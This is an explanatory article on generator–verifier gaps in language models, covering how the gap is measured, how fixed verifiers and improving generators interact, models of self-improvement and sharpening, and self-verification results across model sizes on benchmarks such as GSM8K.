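# How generator–verifier gaps change with model scale and training

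## What the gap is and how it is measured

A generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well language models produce correct answers and how well they judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The model that produces the answers is the generator (some papers write "solver", or "policy" in reinforcement learning). The model or program that judges them is the verifier, and it normally sees the question and the proposed answer but no reference solution. The gap matters because a good verifier lets people improve a generator, either by discarding its bad answers or by training it on the good ones. It is also relevant to whether people can supervise AI systems whose answers they could not have produced themselves.

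In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 10733 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave the factorisation 3 × 3577, which equals 10731. Asked in a fresh session only whether 10733 is divisible by 3, it correctly answered no. Proving by trial division that 10733 is prime takes 27 divisions, one for each prime up to 103, while checking the proposed factor takes one. Across three sets of 500 questions, on primes, US senators and flight connections, GPT-4 averaged 16.6% correct, but it recognised 87% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers.

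The 87% needs careful interpretation because every number in the prime set was prime, so "no" was the right answer to every question about a factor, and a model that always answered "no" would have had a perfect score there. GPT-4 had also answered yes or no before showing any working about 96% of the time. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, the error rate on primes fell to 10% or less. The size of the gap therefore depended on how much the same model wrote before it answered, even with no further training.

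The gap does not always favour the verifier. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with sums of single digits, each in a correct version and a version with an error such as 5 + 8 = 16. Qwen-2.5-1.5B labelled both versions correctly in only about 60% of pairs, while a variant with extra mathematical training did so in 99%. The researchers attributed the failure to the models judging validity in their middle layers but computing most of the sum in higher ones, so the result was not fully available when the judgement was made. Feeding activations from the higher layers back into lower ones greatly improved error detection.

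Whether the gap is positive or negative must be measured, as must whether it grows or shrinks as models get larger and receive more training. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes two opposing trends. Larger models get better at telling good answers from poor ones, but their own poor answers may also become subtler and harder to fault. Which trend is stronger can depend on what "larger" means, who judges whose answers, and how the gap is calculated.

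### Four meanings of scale

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in a model's initial training to predict the next word. Parameter count is only a rough stand-in for it, since two models of equal size may have been trained on very different amounts of text. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plots its results against pretraining FLOPs. It uses only base models, which have had no further training, so that differences in later training don't confound the comparison.

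Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning. It can change a model's behaviour so much that *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) treated a base model and its post-trained version as members of different families. Reasoning training is the part of post-training in which reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, and it makes the worked reasoning longer and better. It also makes generation and verification harder to separate, because a model that checks and revises its work before answering has already done some verification while generating.

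Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. It can be increased by drawing more samples, reasoning for longer or running more checks, all without changing the model, as the prime-number example showed. A study that compares an old small model with a new large one usually changes several of these quantities at once, so its result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

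The pairing of models matters as much. In self-verification, a model judges its own answers, so using a larger model improves the judge but also makes the answers harder to judge. When one model judges another's answers, researchers can change either model while keeping the other fixed. Lu and colleagues further divide these cases by whether the verifier comes from the generator's model family or a different one.

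### The measures on one table of answers

Suppose a generator gives 100 responses to one question, 50 of them correct, and a verifier then accepts or rejects each response. If the question has only one right answer, the correct responses share that final answer but differ in their working.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 35 | 50 |
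| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The usual measures follow from these counts. The last column gives their values for a verifier that accepts answers by tossing a coin.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator accuracy, *a* | correct ÷ all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | correct and accepted ÷ correct | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | wrong and rejected ÷ wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 |
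| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy difference | verification accuracy − *a* | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Precision | *a*·TPR ÷ [*a*·TPR + (1 − *a*)(1 − TNR)] | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Verifier gain | precision − *a* | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| GV-gap | accuracy after reweighting − *a* | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Relative GV-gap | GV-gap ÷ (1 − *a*), question by question | 0.50 | 0.00 |

TPR and TNR need to be reported separately because a verifier can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, the product 592 × 392 = 232,064 must end in 4, since 2 × 2 = 4. A verifier that checked only the last digit would accept every correct answer, giving a TPR of 1, but it would also accept every wrong answer ending in 4. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) found that two Llama 2 models gave 4 as the sixth and last digit in only about 20% of samples,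 so even this crude check would have caught many of their errors. The false-accept rate, 1 − TNR, is 0.30 in the table.

Balanced accuracy weighs the two rates equally, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers, so *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing model judges, recommends it over plain accuracy. If a generator is right 5% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything has a plain accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also balanced the test itself in *Variation in Verification* (2025). From 64 responses per question, they drew eight for the verifier to judge, four correct and four wrong where possible.

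The accuracy difference is the everyday sense of "gap". In the table, the verifier judges 45 + 35 = 80 answers correctly and the generator gets 50 right, a difference of 0.30. But this does not measure how much anyone could gain by using the verifier. The verifier that rejects everything would have an accuracy difference of 0.90 over the generator that is right 5% of the time, even though it would leave no answers to choose from.

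Verifier gain, introduced by Lu and colleagues, measures the benefit of a verifier directly. If the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Here that is 45 of 60, or 0.75, compared with 0.50 without a verifier. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 generator–verifier pairs with real resampling. It correlated considerably more strongly with the observed improvement at ten attempts than at three, as expected for a measure that assumes unlimited attempts. Because precision depends on *a*, verifier gain changes with the generator even when TPR and TNR stay the same.

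Song and colleagues gave the GV-gap its formal definition. Write J(*f*) for the average score of generator *f*. A verifier *g* scores each answer, and a weight function *w* turns the scores into weights that make some answers more likely and others less. If *f*[*w*(*g*)] is the generator's distribution of answers after this reweighting, then

GV-gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f*[*w*(*g*)]) − J(*f*).

If the weight is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for scores below it, the weighting is equivalent to filtering, as in the table. Smoother weights, such as the exponential of the score, correspond to a common form of reinforcement learning.

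With filtering, the GV-gap and the verifier gain are identical for a single question, but they differ when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the 100 answers came from two questions with 50 answers each, an easy one with 40 correct answers and a hard one with 10, and the verifier has the same TPR and TNR on both. It accepts 39 answers to the easy question, of which 36 are correct (0.92), and 21 to the hard one, of which 9 are correct (0.43). Pooled precision is still 45 ÷ 60, so the pooled verifier gain is still 0.25. The GV-gap instead averages over questions. The mean of 0.92 and 0.43 is 0.68, so the gap is 0.18. Resampling until acceptance would also give 0.68, because it yields one answer per question. The pooled verifier gain therefore overstates the verifier's benefit on a mixed set like this one, because the easy question supplies most of the accepted answers. Zhou and colleagues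 average their "verification gain" over questions, which brings it close to the GV-gap, but they use the generator's unfiltered accuracy where the verifier rejects every answer.

The relative GV-gap divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement on that question, then averages the results. In the two-question example, the easy question gives 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.62 and the hard one gives 0.23 ÷ 0.80 = 0.29 (the quotients come from unrounded values), for an average of 0.45. Song and colleagues motivate this measure with the case of a generator that is already 99% accurate. Verification can add at most 0.01 to its accuracy, and the few remaining errors are probably subtle, so even a very good verifier could produce only a small absolute gap. The choice of measure matters because, in their data, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute under some verification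 methods, while the absolute gap did not.

Much of this work relies on best-of-N selection, in which a generator produces N answers to a question and a verifier picks the one it scores highest. Selection succeeds only if at least one of the N answers is correct and the verifier scores a correct answer highest.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the gap from that ceiling, which makes it nearly the opposite quantity. Its "generation-verification gap" is Pass@K, the rate at which at least one of K answers is correct, minus the success rate of the selected answers. In the single-question table, at least one of the 100 answers is correct, so Pass@100 is 1. Picking at random among the accepted answers succeeds 75% of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.25. A perfect verifier would reduce this gap to zero but raise Song and colleagues' gap to 0.50. A "shrinking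 gap" can therefore mean that verification got better or that it got less useful, depending on the definition.

### Correcting for guesses

The main weakness of the accuracy difference is that guessing helps a verifier more than a generator. The worked table hides this because its generator is right half the time. A verifier that guesses between yes and no has a balanced accuracy of 50%, but a generator that guesses at an open question has an accuracy close to zero. For example, the product of two three-digit numbers can be anywhere from 10,000 to 998,001. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, asked small current models for such products, without tools or room for working, and Gemma-4-E2B got 2.6% of them right. A verifier that guessed at random would score 47 percentage points higher. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a guessing generator scores 25% on average,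 so the verifier's advantage from guessing also varies between benchmarks.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects accuracy by subtracting the score of the best trivial strategy. If a share α of the proposed answers is wrong, a verifier that always gives the more common verdict has an accuracy of max(α, 1 − α). A useful verifier must therefore exceed 90% accuracy when α = 0.1 and 50% when α = 0.5.

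In the worked table, the correction reduces the verifier's score to 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. With generator accuracy at 0.50, the difference falls from +0.30 to −0.20. But the subtraction introduces its own bias, because a perfect verifier can now score only 0.50 while a perfect generator scores 1. Youden's J, which *Balanced Accuracy* derives as 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, rescales the verifier's score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Here J is 0.60, so the difference is +0.10. None of these three differences is the true gap. An accuracy difference is safest to read as a trend under one fixed convention, and even then part of a "closing gap" may only reflect the generator rising from zero towards a verifier that started at 50%. Verifier gain and both forms of the GV-gap avoid this problem, because a guessing verifier improves nothing and scores zero.

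Even after correcting for guessing, a verifier's TNR depends on which wrong answers it has to reject. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a question about France's capital, where a verifier will reject "Banana" far more readily than "London". In arithmetic, Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average, so a verifier that just estimated the size of the product would accept most of them. The TNR may therefore fall when a better generator supplies the answers, even if the verifier stays the same.

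### Three kinds of task

Davidson and colleagues distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps, and there is little reason to expect all three to follow the same trend. In computational tasks, checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, but the known methods for solving large generalised puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. This advantage varies by task, and Lu and colleagues note that checking a matrix product offers no comparable shortcut. A model that never learned a country's capital cannot compute it, so Song and colleagues suspected that verification would add little on factual recall. Recognition may still be easier than recall, as it is for people, and Davidson and colleagues' experiments on invented facts suggest that the order in which a model acquires the two abilities matters. A model may also prefer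 better prose than it can write, but aesthetic tasks have no reference answer, and every measure above requires someone to decide first which answers are correct. A gap that widens with scale on school mathematics could stay near zero on trivia, and on essays it could depend mostly on whose preferences define a good one.

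## What arithmetic and theory predict

If researchers replace a generator with a better one while the verifier's TPR and TNR stay the same, most measures of the gap will still change. Only a departure from these expected changes is evidence that verification itself has changed. The next few paragraphs derive the expected change in each measure from the definitions, not from published findings.

### A fixed verifier and an improving generator

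As before, *a* is the generator's accuracy. Write *F* for the false-accept rate. The verifier accepts a share *A* = *a*·TPR + (1 − *a*)·*F* of all answers, so

precision = *a*·TPR ÷ *A*

verifier gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(TPR − *F*) ÷ *A*

relative gain = *a*(TPR − *F*) ÷ *A*

where the relative gain is the pooled counterpart of the relative GV-gap. With a TPR of 0.9 and *F* at 0.3, as in the earlier table of 100 answers, the measures come out as follows.

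| Generator accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain | Relative gain | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.64 | −0.02 |

The verifier is the same in every row, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but the trend in the gap depends on how the gap is measured. Verifier gain rises and then falls, relative gain only rises, and accuracy difference only falls, ending below zero.

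When the verifier accepts an answer, this multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by TPR ÷ *F*, which is 3 in the example. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.43, while odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, which raises it only from 0.90 to about 0.96. Verifier gain depends on the verifier only through this ratio. The gain is largest when *a* = √*F* ÷ (√*F* + √TPR), which is about 0.37 in the example. If *F* were 0.01, the peak would move down to about 0.10, so a very good verifier helps a weak generator most.

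Rejections become less trustworthy as the generator improves. When the generator is 20% accurate, 97% of the answers this verifier rejects are wrong. When it is 90% accurate, only 44% are. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the equivalent formula for critics that flag false claims.

Song and colleagues' GV-gap differs from these formulas because it averages the gap on each question, so a question contributes only if the generator sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. A generator that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half has an accuracy of 0.50, but its GV-gap is zero with any verifier, compared with 0.25 in the table. The gap can therefore fall to zero as a model's answers become more consistent, even if its average accuracy and its verifier stay the same.

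The other departure is quantile filtering, which Song and colleagues used in some of their tests. They kept a fixed share of the answers to each question, such as the top 30%, instead of every answer above a set score. TPR and *F* then cannot both stay fixed as accuracy changes, so part of any trend under quantile filtering comes from the quota. With a 30% quota, if only 20% of the answers are correct, some wrong answers are accepted even under a perfect ranking, and precision cannot exceed 0.67. If 90% are correct, TPR cannot exceed 0.33.

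Song and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, show why baseline accuracy matters. In one test, each model reasoned about its own answers, scored them from 1 to 10 and kept those scoring at least 8. Accuracy rose from 48.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model to 76.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The absolute gap fell from 2.78 to 1.97 percentage points, while the relative gap rose from 10.0% to 13.7%. A single fixed verifier could explain both changes. Fitting the formula above to the smaller model gives a TPR ÷ *F* of 1.12, and the same ratio at the larger model's accuracy predicts a gap of 1.95 points, close to the measured 1.97.

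The same ratio doesn't fit the smallest and largest models in the family. It predicts 2.2 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 72-billion-parameter model, but the actual figures were 0.64 and 2.08. This is a rough check, since the formula ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Each model also judged its own answers, so a constant ratio could mean that better judges faced subtler errors.

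### A model of self-improvement

The analysis so far has treated the verifier as fixed, but when a model trains on its own filtered answers, its abilities to generate and verify change together. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this process with a pair of coupled equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*.

Their variables are uncertainties rather than accuracies, so lower values mean greater capability. Solver uncertainty, *U*ₛ, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to one sampled answer per question. For verifier uncertainty, *U*ᵥ, the model samples several answers to each question (16 in the training experiments), scores them, drops those that score below a threshold, and keeps the remaining answer with the highest length-adjusted probability. *U*ᵥ is the average negative log-probability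 of the answers it keeps. The gap is *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ, and calculating it requires no reference answers.

The model then trains on the answers it kept. Sun and colleagues assume that this lowers both uncertainties at rates set by a "potential energy" *E*, which grows with the gap:

d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E*  and  d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*

Here *t* counts passes through the training data. Replacing *E* with a straight line, *kG* − *b*, gives a solution in which the gap decays exponentially from its starting value *G*₀:

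*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*)·e^(−*k*(α−β)*t*) + *b*/*k*

Solver uncertainty levels off at its starting value minus α(*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) ÷ (α − β). This level is the predicted limit of self-improvement, and a larger initial gap leads to lower final uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues assume that the gap shrinks rather than explain why it does. They take α to be larger than β, meaning that the solver improves faster than the verifier, and with the opposite assumption the same equations would make the gap widen. The leftover gap, *b*/*k*, is also doubtful. They define *E* as zero when the gap is zero and increasing as the gap grows, which should drive the gap to zero. The leftover appears only because the straight line, drawn to match *E* at the start of training, reaches zero while the gap is still positive.

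The paper also gives two values for the effect of the initial gap on final solver uncertainty: −β ÷ (α − β) in the main text and −α ÷ (α − β) in the appendix. Both follow from the limit formula, but under different conditions. The appendix value holds if the gap widens because the initial verifier is better while the initial solver stays the same. The main-text value holds if the gap widens because the initial solver is worse while the initial verifier stays the same. It therefore implies that the worse of two starting solvers would end with lower uncertainty, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, and the equations are best read as a description of the curve's shape.

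Over ten epochs of fine-tuning, exponential curves fitted the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with an R² above 0.9 on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. The model's accuracy on the MATH training questions rose from 30% to 45%. The close fit is only weak evidence for the potential-energy explanation, because many processes that slow down over time would fit an exponential over ten epochs.

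Uncertainty can also fall without accuracy rising. The two were negatively correlated for most other pairs of model and dataset, but almost uncorrelated for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. When Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini judged their MATH answers only as true or false, accuracy eventually fell along with uncertainty, probably because the models had become confident in wrong answers.

None of this predicts what happens with model scale, because the theory does not relate α, β or *k* to parameter count or pretraining compute. Sun and colleagues fitted the constants separately to three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The fitted α was 146 for a version with ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning, and 16 for one that also had mathematical training and reinforcement learning. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model was close to its limit, which is plausible, but they had to measure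 the drop because the theory does not predict it.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a model on its own answers can help, even though it adds no new information, because the model already contains information that is hard to extract. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given response, but finding its single most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every input. If the model tends to give correct responses higher probability, training can help by shifting probability towards responses that already have high probability, which the paper calls sharpening.

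One version of sharpening samples many responses, keeps the one with the highest self-assigned score and fine-tunes on it. Another uses reinforcement learning with the model's own log-probability as the reward and a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old one raised to the power 1 + 1/λ. For example, if three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and λ is 1, squaring and rescaling gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Accuracy rises by 16 percentage points if the first answer is correct but falls by 6 points if the second is correct, in which case further sharpening pushes accuracy towards zero.

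Sharpening depends on the model rating responses correctly. Huang and colleagues prove that the fine-tuning version also needs good responses to be likely enough to appear in the samples, though reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this requirement. They also tested sharpening without training, by choosing the most likely of 50 responses, on six tasks and seven models. This often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step.

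Training on unfiltered answers provides no such direction. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected update is zero, as Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They put Qwen3-1.7B through five rounds of training on its own answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test (57.3% before, 56.7% after) and its overall ability to rank its right answers above its wrong ones barely changed. But its confidence rose, mostly because training used each answer twice and partly because sampling cut off unlikely words. In a single run without either feature, the spread of the model's outputs stayed about the same. A model can therefore become more confident without becoming a better verifier or generator.

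If self-improvement works by sharpening, it should shrink the gap until little is left, because once a model mostly produces the answers it rates highest, filtering by its ratings changes little. Song and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, at similar rates for all sizes. In the 7-billion model, the chance that at least one of many samples was correct also fell, but not when they filtered with the true answers instead of the model's judgements. The lost variety therefore included correct answers that the verifier had failed to recognise.

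The same prediction may apply to reasoning training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites analyses in which the gains from reinforcement learning resemble sharpening, meaning that training concentrates probability on reasoning the base model already supported. If reasoning training mostly does this, self-verification should add less afterward, even if the model judges other models' answers just as well as before.

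### Why complexity theory does not settle the trend

Results in complexity theory describe how the required work grows as a problem gets larger. They don't predict what happens when the problem stays the same and the model gets larger, though people often cite them, along with puzzles such as Sudoku, to justify expecting a generator–verifier gap.

In a made-up example, finding a solution of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps and checking one takes *n*² steps. If a small model can reliably carry out a million steps and a large one a billion, the small model can find solutions up to size 19 and check them up to size 1,000. The large model can find them up to size 29 and check them up to about size 31,600.

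- On a benchmark with problems of size 15, both models can do both tasks, and neither has a gap.
- At size 25, the small model can only check while the large one can also solve, so the gap closes with scale.
- At size 5,000, the small model can do neither and the large one can only check, so the gap opens with scale.

The task's complexity is the same in all three cases. The trend depends on where the benchmark's problems fall relative to the models' abilities.

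Real models also may not use the efficient checking method that the theory assumes. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, which are in principle easier to check than to solve. The Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters solved about 2% or fewer, and filtering their answers by their own judgements gained them almost nothing. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering added another 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data includes many worked examples of checking in mathematics but very few for Sudoku.

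Other questions are no easier to check than to answer. Gutiérrez points out that detecting some false claims takes as much expertise as producing the right answer.

### What would count as a change

If a growing gap means that the verifier gets better at separating right from wrong answers, then TPR ÷ *F* must rise with scale. The clearest sign would be a rising TNR with TPR steady or rising. A falling TNR with TPR steady or falling would show that the verifier is getting worse. If neither rate changes, the verifier's ability to separate answers is constant, even if the headline measure changes.

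Researchers sometimes infer these patterns from the headline measure alone, which can badly mislead them because that measure can stay flat while the verifier gets worse or better. For example, if TPR stays at 0.9 while generator accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the relative gain stays at 0.50 when TNR falls from 0.70 to 0.57. Under the same conditions, the verifier gain stays at 0.05 only if TNR rises from 0.26 to 0.57.

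If a verifier's TPR and *F* both rise with scale, its plain accuracy can improve while its verifier gain falls. Suppose a larger verifier has a TPR of 0.99 instead of 0.90 but accepts 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%. With a generator that is right 90% of the time, its plain accuracy rises from 88% to 94%, but TPR ÷ *F* falls from 3 to about 2 and verifier gain drops from 0.064 to 0.047. The larger verifier has mostly become more lenient, and accepting more wrong answers lowers plain accuracy only slightly when nearly every answer is correct.

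Subtler errors can also lower TNR. In Gutiérrez's model, some errors lie in a blind spot shared by a whole family of critics, and adding more critics from that family never removes them. Suppose 40% of a generator's answers are wrong, a quarter of those errors lie in the blind spot, and the verifier catches 80% of the rest. Its TNR is 0.60. If training then reduces wrong answers to 15% by removing only visible errors, blind-spot errors make up two-thirds of those that remain, and TNR drops to 0.27. To tell whether such a drop came from this change in errors or from a weaker verifier, researchers would have to test the verifier on both the old and new generators' answers.

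They would also need many answers. A hundred answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time contain only about ten wrong ones, so a TNR of 0.70 would have a standard error of roughly 0.14, which is as large as many of the changes a study might be designed to detect.

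## Self-verification across model sizes

The simplest way to look for a trend is to have each model in a range of sizes judge its own answers. Because both the judge and the answers change with model size, this test shows whether larger models gain more from checking themselves, but not how much their judging has improved.

### The first results, from 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each was pretrained on 850 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and had no post-training. The model answered a question, then was given the question again with its answer and chose between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it assigned to "True". The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), guessing the last word of a passage (Lambada),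 arithmetic, GSM8K and short Python programs (HumanEval).

On almost every task, larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. Models of each size also judged answers from the other sizes. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

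A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it rates at 0.7 are correct. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than it improved AUROC. The trend with model size is hard to interpret on GSM8K, arithmetic and code, because the small models got almost everything wrong. A small model that rates all its answers near zero on these tasks looks well calibrated even if it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

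Kadavath and colleagues also compared the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy of those where P(True) was above 0.5. The difference grew with model size, which they took as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. But this difference is a pooled verifier gain, so it can grow just because generator accuracy rises from near zero, and it is also larger when a model recognises which questions are easy.

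Recognising easy questions could raise a verifier's score substantially. In another experiment, the researchers trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its AUROC on new TriviaQA questions was 0.864. Much of the apparent skill at verifying trivia answers may therefore come from recognising familiar questions. AUROC is unaffected by the generator's accuracy as such, but recognising easy questions can still raise it when it compares answers to different questions.

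*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Researchers at OpenAI trained five models to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together, so any knowledge it had when writing a summary should also have been available when judging one. Parameter counts were a poor way to rank the models because their pretraining data differed, so the researchers ranked them by prediction loss on the fine-tuning data.

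They then put the three abilities on one scale:

- Generation is the average quality of a single summary.
- Discrimination is the quality of the better of two summaries, as picked by the model's own flaw score.
- Critique is the quality of the better of two summaries when people pick by how severe a flaw the model's written critique has identified.

If quality is the chance of beating a single summary from the same model, generation scores 0.5 by definition, and a verifier that always picks the best summary scores 0.75.

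The models were better at discrimination than generation on every task they could do at all, and this gap "may be slightly increasing" with scale. On summaries, they were also better at discrimination than critique, by about the same margin at every scale, so the larger models were no closer to explaining all the flaws they could detect. This second gap varied across four artificial tasks with checkable answers, with discrimination ahead of critique on logic puzzles but behind it on addition and reading comprehension.

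Larger models' summaries were also harder to criticise. The share in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Even among summaries where people had found a flaw, models wrote fewer helpful critiques of those written by larger models. Self-critique still improved with scale because the critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise.

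These results depend on human judges, who miss some flaws. In a separate test on longer passages, people found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries when they worked alone and in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the positive trend was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

### Twenty-one base models on school mathematics

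Song and colleagues ran a much larger test on 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model produced 128 answers to each of 1,320 GSM8K questions and then judged each answer once. They tried three kinds of verification:

- In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability of "Correct" relative to "Incorrect", with no reasoning first.
- In reasoned verification, the model writes a short justification and then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
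- In tournament verification, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance, so that five rounds reduce 32 answers to one.

The table gives the results for reasoned scores when only answers scoring at least 8 are kept. Accuracy and the relative gap are in per cent, and the absolute gap is in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Relative gap ÷ accuracy |
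|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2 | 2.14 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 1.84 | 5.5 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | 1.69 | 8.0 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3 | 1.84 | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 2.47 | 15.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.78 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
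| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4 | 1.97 | 13.7 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.08 | 14.3 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6 | 0.97 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 3.44 | 12.2 | 0.25 |

The smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own work this way. Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gap was zero or negative under nearly all verification methods for the smallest Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 models and for Llama-2 7B, but their figures support this only for Qwen-1.5, which had a negative gap in six of eight settings. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of eight, and multiple-choice filtering raised its accuracy by as much as 4.6 points.

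Among the larger models, the relative gap mostly rises with size, while the absolute gap shows no clear trend. Qwen-1.5's absolute gap stays between 1.7 and 2.5 points from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Song and colleagues found the same contrast on MATH in tests of four model families, including the newer Qwen-2.5. They conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so each doubling of compute would add the same number of points.

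The evidence for a straight line is weak. Qwen-1.5 has seven models, but no other family on GSM8K has more than four, and the Qwen-1.5 series dips at 7 billion parameters. The curves also bend in opposite directions, with most of the rise coming between 13 and 70 billion parameters in Llama-2 but between 0.5 and 1.5 billion in Qwen-2. If the larger Qwen-2 models all trained on the same amount of text, a straight line would require the 1.5-billion model to have used more than 1,500 times the compute of the 0.5-billion one, which is implausible for a model three times the size. A rising curve fits the data, but its shape seems to differ between families.

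### How much of the rise is arithmetic

With a fixed verifier whose TPR ÷ *F* is only slightly above 1, the relative gap is roughly proportional to the generator's accuracy. This relationship holds for each question, so differences in difficulty distort the relative gap less than they do the absolute gap. The relationship is less reliable when a model answers many of the questions correctly every time. An unchanging verifier would therefore give a constant value in the last column of the table.

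For Qwen-2 from 1.5 billion parameters upward, the column is flat or falls slightly, so higher accuracy alone could explain the whole rise from 10.0 to 14.3. The same is true of Qwen-1.5 between 4 and 32 billion parameters. But the smallest models are well below the rest of their families, and Qwen-1.5 72B is well above the rest of its family. In Llama-2 the ratio grows about eightfold, which accuracy cannot explain. In Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which have two models each, accuracy accounts for a little over half of the rise. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain all of the relative trend, but the remaining trend is smaller and less consistent than the one in the published curves.

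A larger model can be a better judge even if the ratio is flat. Song and colleagues separated generating from judging by having each Qwen-2 model judge every other model's answers, again with reasoned scores. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
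| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

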